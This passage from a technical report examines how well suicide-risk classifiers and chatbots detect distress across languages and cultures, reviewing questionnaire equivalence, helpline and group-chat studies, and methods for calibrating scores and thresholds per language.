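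Two smaller comparisons found more problems. Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020), in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, tested 413 students in China and 416 in Germany. Reich, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, compared 1,670 Germans with 307 Turkish immigrants, some of whom answered in German and some in Turkish.

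| Study | Groups | PHQ-9 questions that worked differently | Suicidal-thoughts question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galenkamp and colleagues | Six ethnic groups in Amsterdam | None | Equivalent |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chinese and German students | Interest, sleep, tiredness, movement | Equivalent |
| Reich and colleagues | Turkish immigrants answering in Turkish or in German | Interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite | Equivalent |
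| Reich and colleagues | Germans and Turkish immigrants, all answering in German | Appetite, concentration | Equivalent |

Immigrants who answered in Turkish scored 1.04 standard deviations higher for depression than those who answered in German on all nine questions. The gap was 1.03 on the unbiased questions alone, so the biases between the Turkish and German versions almost cancelled out.

The PHQ-15, a separate questionnaire on physical symptoms, failed in the Chinese–German comparison even after Zhou and colleagues made allowances for the worst questions. At similar overall symptom levels, Chinese students were more likely to report a pounding heart or shortness of breath, and German students were more likely to report headaches and back pain. The two groups seem to notice or report symptoms in different parts of the body, so the common belief that Chinese people express distress through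 the body and Europeans through feelings is too simple to explain these results.

*Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9* (Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues, 2025) also reports full equivalence, finding that the PHQ-9 worked the same way among 12,124 people in 15 countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean. The published statistics raise a doubt, however, because the model has 24 degrees of freedom per group and the comparison by country has 144, which would fit six groups rather than 15.

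The question on suicidal thoughts, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, did well in all of these tests. Sleep and appetite vary with climate, work and digestive illness as well as with mood, so it makes sense that questions about them work less well across cultures. But the result for suicidal thoughts is less secure than it looks, because few people say yes to that question, which makes bias harder to detect, and only 116 people in Reich and colleagues' study answered in Turkish. The Amsterdam study had far more participants, but it counted a question as biased only if ethnicity explained at least 2% of the variation in answers that depression did not, so it could have missed a small bias.

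The tests also use the question as a measure of depression. They show that equally depressed people answer it alike, but people with equally serious suicidal thoughts might still answer it differently. Because the question combines a wish to be dead with thoughts of self-harm, answers to it can't distinguish the South African women who only wished to be dead from those who had a plan.

The larger limitation for chat services is that a questionnaire supplies the words, so respondents only have to recognise a thought and say how often they have had it. Chat users have to raise the subject and find their own words, which is where idioms, shame and fear of the police have the most influence. Two groups could therefore give identical PHQ-9 answers but write very different messages, which a classifier might score quite differently.

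The evidence from questionnaires also suggests that if a chatbot follows an ambiguous remark with a plain question about suicidal thoughts, the reply may be easier to compare across languages than the remark was. However, people may answer a chatbot less candidly than they answer a researcher.

### One country, many cultures

Companies usually know a user's country and language, but each country is too varied for a single list of idioms and a single threshold to work well across it.

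A base rate for "Surinamese users", for example, would be wrong for people of both South-Asian and African Surinamese origin. In the Amsterdam study, 12.5% of people of South-Asian Surinamese origin reported thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks, compared with 6.5% of those of African Surinamese origin. Both groups trace their families to the same country, live in the same city and answered in the same language. The equivalence tests suggest that most of this gap is real.

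Language is not much better as a guide. Arabic speakers live under very different laws on suicide depending on the country, and the refugees in Germany no longer lived under the laws of their home countries. Idioms also cross borders. Many Nepalis now use the English word "tension" for everyday distress, as do people in India. A classifier that looked only for traditional Nepali expressions would miss this newer usage in Kathmandu, and one that gave "tension" its American meaning could misunderstand the user.

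Age and education also matter. Zhou and colleagues warn that their Chinese students grew up with more Western influence than their parents did and may be more willing to talk about feelings. The students are probably closer to the typical chatbot user than a 70-year-old farmer is, but a service tuned to them may not work for the farmer.

The Nepal study shows most clearly why it matters whom researchers consult. When Kohrt and colleagues showed the draft questionnaire to focus groups, the high-caste men objected to the question about suicide, and one said that only mad people have such thoughts. The women's groups and a group made up mostly of men from ethnic minorities wanted to keep it. One woman called suicide a serious problem for girls and women, and described wives who attempt it after fights with their husbands. The high-caste men were in a separate group, so the others could disagree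 freely, and the researchers kept the question.

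## What tests show about classifiers in different languages

If communities express despair in different words, a classifier's recall probably differs between languages. The size of the difference is hard to measure because recall figures for two languages usually come from different people, websites and raters. A study of calls to a Lebanese helpline avoids most of this problem by scoring the same calls twice, once in Arabic and once in English translation.

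### The same calls in Arabic and English

The organisation Embrace runs Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline with the health ministry. Its operators assess callers with the Columbia scale and record which of the five levels of suicidal thinking are present. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used those records as reference labels in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*. Software at the helpline transcribed the Levantine Arabic calls and removed names, so the recordings never left the service. A language model then translated the transcripts into English.

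The researchers counted a call as high risk if the caller's suicidal thoughts included a method, an intention to act or a plan (levels 3 to 5). They fine-tuned (further trained) five language models on 237 of the 297 calls usable for this task and tested them on the other 60, 18 of which were high risk. They fine-tuned and tested each model once in Arabic and once in English, using the same calls and labels.

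Three of the models are general-purpose and two specialise in Arabic. The table gives their sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | High-risk calls found (of 18), Arabic | English | False alarms (of 42), Arabic | English | ROC-AUC, Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1.5 billion | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 66.4% | 85.2% |
| General, 14 billion | 8 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 87.7% | 81.9% |
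| General, 70 billion | 10 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| Arabic-centred, 8 billion | 6 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 83.1% | 89.4% |
| Arabic-centred, 70 billion | 12 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 90.6% | 91.3% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk call scores higher than a randomly chosen call that isn't high-risk, so 50% is no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues report false alarms for only two of the ten results, but the rest follow from their other scores.

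The study's main comparison uses the best model for each language, which found 66.7% of the high-risk calls in Arabic and 88.9% in English. Because these are different models, the gap could reflect the model as well as the language. The gap was wider when the same general 70-billion-parameter model was used for both languages, finding 55.6% in Arabic and 88.9% in English. The Arabic-centred model of the same size found 66.7% in both.

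The 14-billion-parameter model ranked calls by risk better in Arabic than in English, yet it found only 44.4% of the high-risk calls in Arabic, compared with 72.2% in English, because it flagged just 11 of the 60 Arabic calls and 23 of the English ones. Nobody had tuned the thresholds. Each model gave whichever answer it rated as more probable, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.5, and fewer calls reached it in Arabic. A lower threshold would have found more of the Arabic callers at risk, but ROC-AUC can't show how many more because it averages over every possible threshold.

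The smaller Arabic-centred model flagged even fewer Arabic calls. Six of the seven it flagged were high risk, a precision of 86%, but it missed 12 of the 18 high-risk callers.

The smallest model found fewer high-risk calls in Arabic and also raised more false alarms, which thresholds alone can't explain. It was worse at telling high-risk Arabic calls from the rest. The general 70-billion-parameter model also ranked the Arabic calls less well, but the gap was smaller.

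These results come from only 18 calls, so each call changes recall by 5.6 percentage points. For the best model in each language, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 44% to 84% in Arabic and 67% to 97% in English. Ma and colleagues conclude that this evidence does not show a difference between the two languages.

Comparing results on the same calls can detect a difference between the languages slightly better than those intervals suggest. The general 70-billion model found six more calls in English than in Arabic. If it also found every call in English that it had found in Arabic, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it missed one or two of those calls in English, the figure would be 7% or 11%. With five models to pick from, the largest gap is also more likely to be due to chance than these figures suggest. No model found more high-risk calls in Arabic than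 in English, which is some evidence of a real difference, but all five read the same 18 calls in the same translation, so their results aren't independent.

### Milder suicidal thoughts

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the two lowest levels, a wish to be dead and non-specific thoughts of suicide, which were present in 39 of 75 test calls. In eight of the ten pairs of results, ROC-AUC was lower for these milder thoughts than for high risk. The Arabic-centred 70-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% for the milder thoughts and 90.6% for high risk in Arabic. The general 70-billion-parameter model scored 87.3% and 92.6% in English.

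The researchers think this is because people talk directly about a method or a plan but express milder thoughts indirectly, in ways that sound much like the ordinary distress helpline staff hear all day. This is plausible, and it would make people at level 1 harder to detect for a chat service that wants to reach them. However, better ranking did not always mean higher recall. In Arabic, all five models detected a smaller share of the high-risk calls than of the milder ones, so at the thresholds used they missed some of the most serious cases.

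Recall in a chat service could easily be lower than any of these figures. The helpline's operators assessed callers with the Columbia scale during the call, so many transcripts probably contain a direct question about suicide and the caller's answer. Chat users often have to raise the subject themselves. High-risk calls also made up 30% of this test, hundreds of times the share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal thinking. The sample left out calls longer than ten minutes.

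### Translating before classifying

Translating every message into English first would let a company maintain one classifier for everyone. The Lebanese results are encouraging, because the models did at least as well with the English transcripts as with the untranslated ones, even though the English contained errors from both speech recognition and translation. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on so much more English that this makes up for what the translation loses. They also warn against assuming the same would hold for other services or other translation software.

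The translation was incomplete or garbled for 29 of 438 transcripts (6.6%), and the researchers dropped those calls from both languages. That was right for a fair comparison, but a live service can't drop a user. If it treated every failed translation as a conversation without risk, and translation failed as often for risk cases as for others, a recall of 88.9% would fall to about 83%.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, used a language model to pick out features relevant to suicide risk from transcripts of recordings of Chinese adolescents. They kept those features in both Chinese and English. This method detected risk about as well as using the Chinese features alone or the transcripts themselves. This too suggests that an English version can keep enough of the meaning, at least once a model has found the relevant parts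 in the original.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) reports detection tests of seven language models on eight sets of online posts, four about depression and four about suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Scores fell when the posts had been machine-translated into English and then back into their original language, which damaged the text. A service would have no reason to translate posts back, and the result doesn't show how a classifier performs when it reads the English version.

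The F1 scores for the translated posts, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, also fell by strangely regular amounts. With the prompting method that usually worked best, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 on all eight sets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost exactly 0.06. Yet the quality of the translations varied widely. On a measure of how much meaning survived the round trip, the Portuguese posts scored 0.86 and the Spanish posts scored 0.36. Scores on eight different sets of posts would not normally fall by identical amounts, and these drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the decline varies by language. The figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

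The scores on the original posts are more useful. On the four sets about suicidal thoughts, the best F1 was 0.95 in Thai, 0.95 in Portuguese, 0.92 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish. The lower Spanish score may reflect the data rather than the language, because the Spanish set is the smallest, with 1,068 posts, and the sets differ in who labelled them and how. Only the Portuguese set is listed as having expert labels. There is no English set for comparison.

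### Detecting risk in Chinese group chats

Unlike most online posts, a chat message may mean little without the messages around it. For the *SuiChat-CN* test, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They divided these into 13,312 stretches of conversation and sorted them into six categories, from no risk to encouraging somebody else's suicide. The models had to name the category, so the test measures detection.

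One of their examples shows why context matters. A user writes about dying and suicide, which would set off any keyword filter, but a friend's reply shows that the user has just lost a game. In another conversation, someone at high risk uses only words that look harmless.

The team counted 37.6% of the high-risk conversations as containing only implicit signals, such as slang and euphemism. A filter that looked for explicit words would miss all of them. The exact figure is uncertain because the count used a list of 52 explicit and 390 implicit signals, while the team's full list had 2,142 explicit and 1,366 implicit ones. The figure would be too high if some conversations counted as implicit contained explicit words that were missing from the shorter list. On the other hand, the dataset only includes conversations that contained a word from the full list, so it leaves out people who used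 none of those words.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the models depended on suicide-related words by hiding those words from them. Large models seem to rely on keywords less than one might fear. GPT-5's F1 fell only from 72.0% to 70.1% without them, and to 69.2% when it was shown just the suspicious message without the rest of the conversation. Hiding the keywords lowered the F1 of Llama 3 8B, a small model, from 32.5% to 18.5%. Wang and colleagues write that missing keywords hurt performance across the board, but five of the 21 models in their main table did better without them.

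The team also tested the models on only the first part of each chat. The models recognised harmless chats early on, but they were poor at recognising suicide attempts until they had most of the conversation. A service that scores a conversation only once, near the start, could miss the most urgent cases.

The dataset probably makes detection look easier than it is. Seventeen language models voted on the labels for a large part of the data, and the team threw out the 36% of conversations on which the models' labels didn't agree, which were likely the ambiguous ones. The test also has no English counterpart, so it can't show whether detection works less well for Chinese speakers than for English speakers.

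None of these tests covers the crisis classifiers that the large chat services run. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures quoted earlier don't include a classifier's recall in Arabic, Korean or even English.

### Tests that score the reply

Several tests of indirect expression measure how well a chatbot replies, which is a different ability from detecting risk. A chatbot can detect a risk and still reply badly, or routinely recommend professional help without detecting any risk. These tests can't measure a classifier's recall, but they show how current models respond to people who hint at distress.

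In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model play American-style teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, following scenarios written by American clinicians. A second model marked the replies against safety criteria. On indirect suicide risk, the chatbots failed in 225 of 435 cases (52%). Telling them that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that safety came first did not change this figure, but it cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%.

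Each scenario came in several versions, which varied in how open the teenager was and whether they accepted help. A chatbot failed the scenario if it failed any one version, so the 52% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. Even so, these are current models, and indirect expression is difficult for them by itself, since the failures can't be due to a foreign language.

Mock and colleagues also examined the notes some chatbots make before replying, which allowed detection and response to be assessed separately. At the start of a conversation, the notes identified a warning sign as a safety concern 69% of the time. In another 30% of cases they mentioned the detail without connecting it to any risk, and in 1% they left it out. Across all the safety criteria, replies failed 66% of the time when the notes did not identify the risk, 58% when they identified it without planning everything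 the situation required, and 14% when they included a full plan.

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion. It tested models' replies, although its title suggests a test of detection. The team generated 1,308 English messages that hint at suicidal thoughts, and GPT-4 judged whether eight models' replies were suitable. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama 3 70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5. When the team then warned the models that the person had been expressing existential concerns, harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies fell for six. This suggests that failing to notice the hints was not the models' only problem.

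Every message in that test was meant to express suicidal thoughts, so the test could not measure false alarms. A chatbot that treated every user as being in crisis could have scored well. The models tested are also at least a generation out of date.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested chatbot replies in Mexican Spanish. One language model plays a person seeking help, and another scores the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 19 measures. The scoring guide for crisis detection lists indirect Mexican expressions. A separate measure is for offering crisis resources that suit the user's country, such as Mexican helplines. In one scenario, a woman insists that she is just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days, has given away her cat and has cancelled her therapy because there is no point.

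The three chatbots tested had similar averages, between 8.1 and 8.8, but scores varied widely when Chacón Sartori ran the same scenarios five times. Claude Opus 4.7, the steadiest of the three, scored anywhere from 2 to 10 for offering crisis resources. GPT-5.5 had scored 6 for crisis detection in the first run and averaged 9.4 over the five repeats. One run per language would therefore be a very poor way to compare Spanish with English. *EMPATH* has an English half, but the study did not run it, so the two languages can't be compared yet.

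### What models assume about culture

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked language models to imagine a person with depression from one of six countries and choose that person's symptoms from a list of 14, five of them physical. The study did not test detection or replies. Clinical studies have often found that patients in China, Japan and India report more physical symptoms, and patients in the United States, Canada and Australia more emotional ones. With instructions in English, the models reproduced that pattern in only three of 30 settings. Switching to Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought them closer to it in 15 of the 30, the number expected by chance.

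Sakai and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the models, but the questionnaires and interviews described earlier don't fit such a simple divide. A model that reproduced the pattern perfectly might therefore be repeating a stereotype. It is more worrying that the nationality hardly changed the answers. Several models selected fatigue for nearly everybody, and one tended to select low mood. A classifier built on such a model may apply one idea of depression to all its users.

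### Why recall may be lower in some languages

A shortage of local training data is the best-supported explanation, since a few hundred or a few thousand good local examples can greatly improve a model's results. Before any training on helpline calls, the Arabic-centred 70-billion-parameter model found none of the 18 high-risk calls in Arabic and ranked calls only slightly better than chance. After training on 237 calls, it found 12. In the Chinese group chats, training raised Llama 3 8B's F1 from 23% to 83%, higher than any larger model scored without that training.

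Good labelled examples are scarce outside English. For *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram (2025) had to build their own collection of Turkish posts, which three people and two language models labelled. They found that popular models performed questionably at detecting suicidal ideation without further training. They also question the English collections, because many researchers use ready-made labels without checking how they were produced.

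Translating an existing dataset is cheaper than collecting new data in each language. Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega (2025), in *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts*, translated Spanish tweets into English, German, Catalan, Portuguese and Italian and trained models on the result. The best models had F1 scores above 85%. But a model trained on tweets translated into German learns how Spanish speakers express suicidal thoughts, and its training data lacks expressions that only German speakers use. Translated test tweets lack them too, so a high score on those tweets wouldn't reveal the problem. The original labels may also no longer fit if translation makes a remark sound milder or more alarming.

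Dialect and script add to the shortage. People in crisis speak Levantine Arabic, not the formal Arabic of newspapers, and many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. The clearest measurements come from tests on hate speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether five systems could tell hateful statements without slurs from harmless statements that look similar, in 11 languages. Averaged across nine of the languages, ROC-AUC was 65% for a small safety model and 81% for a larger one of the same family. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi in Latin letters it stayed at 54%. Two of the authors work for a company that builds safety systems, but the tests used public data and openly available models. If the same pattern holds for suicidal messages, better models could raise average performance while widening the gap between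 languages.

Other general safety models show similar gaps. The model described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which checks chatbots' replies for harmful content, misses 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English. These rates are for harmful content in general, not self-harm in particular.

Speech recognition matters wherever people talk to a chatbot aloud. Ma and colleagues mention crying, broken speech and overlapping voices, which are all more likely in a crisis. They did not check the transcripts against manual ones, so transcription errors may have caused some of the misses in their table. The same errors were present in both Arabic and English, so they can't explain the gap between the two languages, but they could have lowered recall in both.

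Systems that rely on keywords can both flag harmless statements and miss harmful ones. One of the systems Sabadin and colleagues tested was a simple list of offensive words. In English, where the list matched a lot of text, it flagged 53% of the harmless statements. In Arabic, it flagged only 4% of them but missed all the hateful statements. A list of suicide-related words would probably behave the same way, with results in each language depending on how thoroughly the list was compiled. The large models in the Chinese tests performed almost as well without the keywords, so reliance on keywords better explains the errors of word lists and small classifiers than those of the newest models.

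Some of the shortfall comes from models rarely flagging anything, rather than from failing to understand a language. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several safety models achieve high precision outside English this way. On one multilingual test, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 95% and a recall of 29%, much like the models in the Lebanese study that flagged very little.

Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of the harmless statements in French and 58% in Portuguese. It ranked statements poorly in both languages, but the shared threshold led to more misses for French speakers and more false alarms for Portuguese speakers.

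## How to calibrate scores and thresholds for each language

Recall can be low in a language because the classifier gives lower scores to everything written in it, or because its scores don't separate risk cases well from ordinary conversations. Lowering the threshold fixes the first problem but does little for the second, so a company needs to know which problem the classifier has before changing anything.

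### Two faults with the same symptom

Suppose English scores follow the invented pattern used for Country B, with the threshold at 2.27. In a second language, every score is lower by 1 (a shifted scale). In a third, only the risk cases score lower (poor separation).

| | English | Shifted scale | Poor separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score without risk | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean score of risk cases | 3 | 2 | 2 |
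| Recall at threshold 2.27 | 77% | 39% | 39% |
| False-positive rate at 2.27 | 1.2% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| Threshold that gives 77% recall | 2.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| False-positive rate at that threshold | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold by 1 restores the English results exactly when the scale is shifted, but when separation is poor, it raises false alarms from about 11,700 to about 102,000 per million conversations. At a base rate of 0.05%, this finds about 187 more people, with nearly 500 extra false alarms for each. The company in the earlier example would accept only 200 per person found.

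Recall alone doesn't show whether a language's scores have shifted or whether they separate risk from non-risk conversations poorly. The alert rate can reveal a shift without any labels. Nearly all conversations involve no risk, so when their scores fall, the alert rate drops from 1.2% to 0.07%. Poor separation, as in the earlier Korean example, barely changes the alert rate, so finding it requires labelled risk cases.

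Real classifiers can have either fault or both. The 14-billion-parameter model in the Lebanese study seemed to have mainly a threshold problem, since it ranked Arabic calls more accurately than English ones but flagged fewer of them. Du, Nguyen and colleagues found both faults in a much larger test, reported in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026). They gave 25 language models the same multiple-choice tasks in 14 languages, including judging whether a text was harmful, and accepted an answer only if the model's confidence reached a threshold.

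At a threshold where 95% of accepted answers were correct in English, only 90% were correct in Tamil. The models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (ROC-AUC 85.3%) than in English (89.5%). A separate threshold for Tamil could raise the accuracy of accepted answers to 95%, but only if the models withheld 40% of their answers, compared with 15% in English.

Poor separation calls for a better model or more information about the user. The base model can greatly affect accuracy. Du and colleagues tested two models from one developer that were built on different base models. In Tamil, one lost 15 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost 3. Further training on a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses but did not eliminate them.

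### Rescaling the scores

The simplest way to recalibrate a language is logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, which turns a score *s* into a probability:

probability of risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The company chooses *a* and *b* to make the labels in a sample of that language's conversations as probable as possible. The slope *a* says how much the evidence for risk grows with each extra point of score, and *b* moves the whole curve up or down. In the invented example, with a base rate of 0.05%, the correct values are:

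| | *a* | *b* | Score at which risk reaches 0.5% | Recall there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | −12.1 | 2.27 | 77% |
| Shifted scale | 3 | −9.1 | 1.27 | 77% |
| Poor separation | 2 | −9.6 | 2.15 | 44% |

Recalibration makes the probabilities accurate in all three languages, but where the scores poorly separate people at risk from everyone else, recall rises only from 39% to 44%. The rule that weighs missed cases against false alarms doesn't lower the threshold further because each additional person detected would bring too many false alarms. A company could therefore report excellent calibration in a language where its system misses most of the people at risk.

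Temperature scaling is a simpler version that adjusts only the slope. Du and colleagues fitted it separately for each language with 500 labelled items, which reduced the average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English setting overcorrected and left the models underconfident. Temperature scaling also can't move the curve sideways, so it can't properly correct a crisis classifier whose scores are shifted.

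Isotonic recalibration assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts labelled conversations by score and averages the labels of any neighbours that are out of order. If six conversations have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 from lowest score to highest, the third and fourth are out of order, so both get a probability of 0.5. The resulting probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. Six labels are too few to establish that a high score means certain risk, and a low-scoring group with no risk cases gets a probability of exactly zero. At a banner threshold of 0.5%, only one conversation in 200 is a risk case, so even a few hundred labels provide little information about the curve near that threshold. Platt scaling is usually the safer choice for a language with few risk cases.

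Some results suggest that calibrating a threshold for each language takes little labelled data. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) trained lightweight classifiers on news and tweets in African languages and sent uncertain cases to a person. A single threshold estimated from all the languages together was meant to keep the correct label among the options 90% of the time. It did so on average, but only 77.5% of the time for Somali news. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%, and 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough.

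Those tasks involved sorting news by topic and tweets by sentiment, where every category is fairly common. At a base rate of 0.05%, 200 random conversations would usually contain no risk cases. Finding 100 would take about 200,000 conversations.

Reviewers can find cases faster by reading more of the high-scoring conversations, provided that the analysis weights the sample to match ordinary traffic. If they read all the high scorers but only one in 1,000 of the rest, each risk case they find among the rest counts as 1,000. Finding just one could then greatly change the recall estimate.

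### A German helpline model

Few studies of suicide detection report calibration. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) does, for a model trained on chats with krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Three trained raters sorted 1,348 sessions into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal ideation (the two lowest Columbia levels), and advanced suicidal engagement, which covers thoughts of a method, intent, preparation and attempts.

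The model misclassified a reported 1% of suicidal sessions as non-suicidal. It was much less reliable at classifying severity, with a recall of 65% for ideation and 72% for advanced engagement. A service could rely on such a model more for deciding who sees a helpline number than for deciding whose case is urgent.

Thomas measured the quality of the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.10, and an older kind of text model scored 0.18. But for both suicidal categories, the model overestimated risk at low probabilities and underestimated it above 0.5. Thomas concludes that the model needs recalibration before clinical use.

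The component of the Brier score that measures how far predictions separate cases can't exceed 0.222 in this dataset, but the published figure for ideation is 0.863. This is probably a misprint for 0.0863, which would make the average Brier score about 0.09, close to the published 0.10.

The study also tested clinical utility with decision curve analysis, which subtracts false alarms from correct flags after weighting them by their relative harm:

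net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the probability threshold. For advanced engagement, net benefit was 0.20 to 0.25 at thresholds from 0.15 to 0.30, better than flagging everyone or no one. A value of 0.20 is equivalent to finding 20 cases per 100 sessions with no false alarms.

We can learn little from these figures about a general chatbot. Thomas duplicated sessions from the rarer categories until each made up a third of the test set. Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, so at a base rate of 0.05% it could be at most 0.0005. At the thresholds used, one missed case also counts as much as about two to six false alarms, which might suit human review but is far from the 200 assumed for a banner. Thomas also warns that calibration faults may have made the model look more useful than it is.

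### Estimating the base rate without labels

A company entering a new market has plenty of conversations there but no labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new base rate from the classifier's outputs alone. With two classes, their method is the Rogan–Gladen formula. With more, such as the Columbia levels, it solves one equation for each predicted class:

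***m*** = *C**q***, so ***q*** = *C*⁻¹***m***

The list ***m*** holds the share of new conversations that the classifier puts in each class, and ***q*** holds the true shares. Each entry in the table *C* is the share of conversations from one true class that the classifier put in a given class in the old labelled data. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its errors differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. The company can then use the estimate of ***q*** in the base-rate correction.

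All this assumes label shift. If risk cases look the same in Korean and English, their scores have the same distribution, so a threshold that catches 77% of risk cases in one population also catches 77% in the other, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. If people express risk differently, *C* is wrong for the new language, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) notes that neither the estimate nor its margin of error then has any guarantee.

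The formula can be badly wrong for the invented languages. With a shifted scale, it gives a base rate of −1.4%, which is obviously impossible. With poor separation, it gives 0.025%, which is believable but only half the true rate. A company that trusted this figure would conclude that risk was rarer and raise its threshold to 2.49. Recall would fall from 39% to 31%, so the classifier would miss even more people at risk in the language where it already performs worst.

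Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the old labelled examples to match the estimated class shares, then checking whether they resemble the new data. This would catch many changes in ordinary conversations, but a change affecting only one conversation in 2,000 would be very hard to detect. English and Korean text also differ in ways unrelated to risk.

Newer estimators don't remove the difficulty. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) beat a leading alternative on two standard image collections, but it also assumes that examples of each class look the same in the new data as in the old. That assumption is less likely to hold for crisis detection, because descriptions of despair vary more between countries than pictures of digits do.

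### Languages with few labelled cases

Suppose reviewers have found only four risk cases in Hausa, and these score 1.5 points lower on average than English ones. The true gap could easily be 0.5 or 2.5. Partial pooling combines this weak evidence with what the company knows from other languages:

estimate = *w* × (the language's own gap) + (1 − *w*) × (the average gap across languages)

*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ *n*)

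Here τ² is the variance of the true gap between languages, σ² is the variance of individual scores within one language, and *n* is the number of labelled risk cases. If the average gap is 0.4, τ is 0.5 and σ is 1, four cases give a weight of 50% and an estimate of 0.95. With 100 cases, the weight is 96% and the estimate is 1.46, so the estimate depends more on the language's own data as they accumulate.

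Pooling reduces error on average, but it can increase error for an unusual language. If the true gap in Hausa is 1.5, lowering the threshold by only 0.95 leaves recall at 57% instead of 77%. A company should pool languages whose speakers express distress in similar ways, if it can find out which they are. *CREST* (2025) describes grouping 100 languages into clusters and training a safety classifier on 13 of those languages. Such clusters might be a reasonable starting point, but grouping languages for a safety classifier doesn't show that their speakers express suicidal thoughts in similar ways.

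Users also belong to several groups. A Hausa speaker in Manchester may be a student, a recent migrant and someone who mixes Hausa with English. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. About 2% of the Hausa speakers who receive a probability of 2% should be risk cases, and the same should hold for students and for migrants.

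Meta already does this on hundreds of models. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work there, describe the method in *MCGrad*. The company lists features, such as age and country, instead of defining every group. The method builds small decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where predictions are too high or too low, corrects those predictions, and repeats the search on the corrected scores until a separate sample shows no further improvement.

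In live tests at Meta, the method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On 11 public datasets, it cut a measure of the worst calibration error in any group by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic recalibration. Isotonic recalibration did better across the whole population, which is what it is designed to improve. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to scores for how far to trust a language model's answers.

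Crisis detection would be a harder test than the public datasets, where the rarer outcome made up at least 11% of cases. Tax and colleagues prevent the trees from correcting groups with too little evidence. At their default setting, a group with an average predicted risk of 0.05% would need about 40,000 labelled conversations, or roughly 20 expected risk cases, to get its own correction, so small communities would mostly not get one. The researchers also warn that the method can make predictions worse if the population changes afterwards, and they did not test it on text.

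### Choosing the threshold

With calibrated scores, the cost rule gives a starting threshold for each language. The company then needs to check that the threshold finds enough people. A recall figure based on a few cases is poor evidence of that. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 random conversations with Ash. Only six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the language-model judge had flagged all six. Recall was 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

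It is safer to require the lower end of the interval to reach the target. For a target of 80%, the requirements are:

| Labelled risk cases | Cases the classifier must flag | Random conversations needed to find them, at a base rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 50 | 46 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 89 | 200,000 |
| 200 | 172 | 400,000 |

Even a perfect result on fewer than 17 cases would not be enough. Teams should also choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, because a threshold will look better than it really is on the cases used to choose it.

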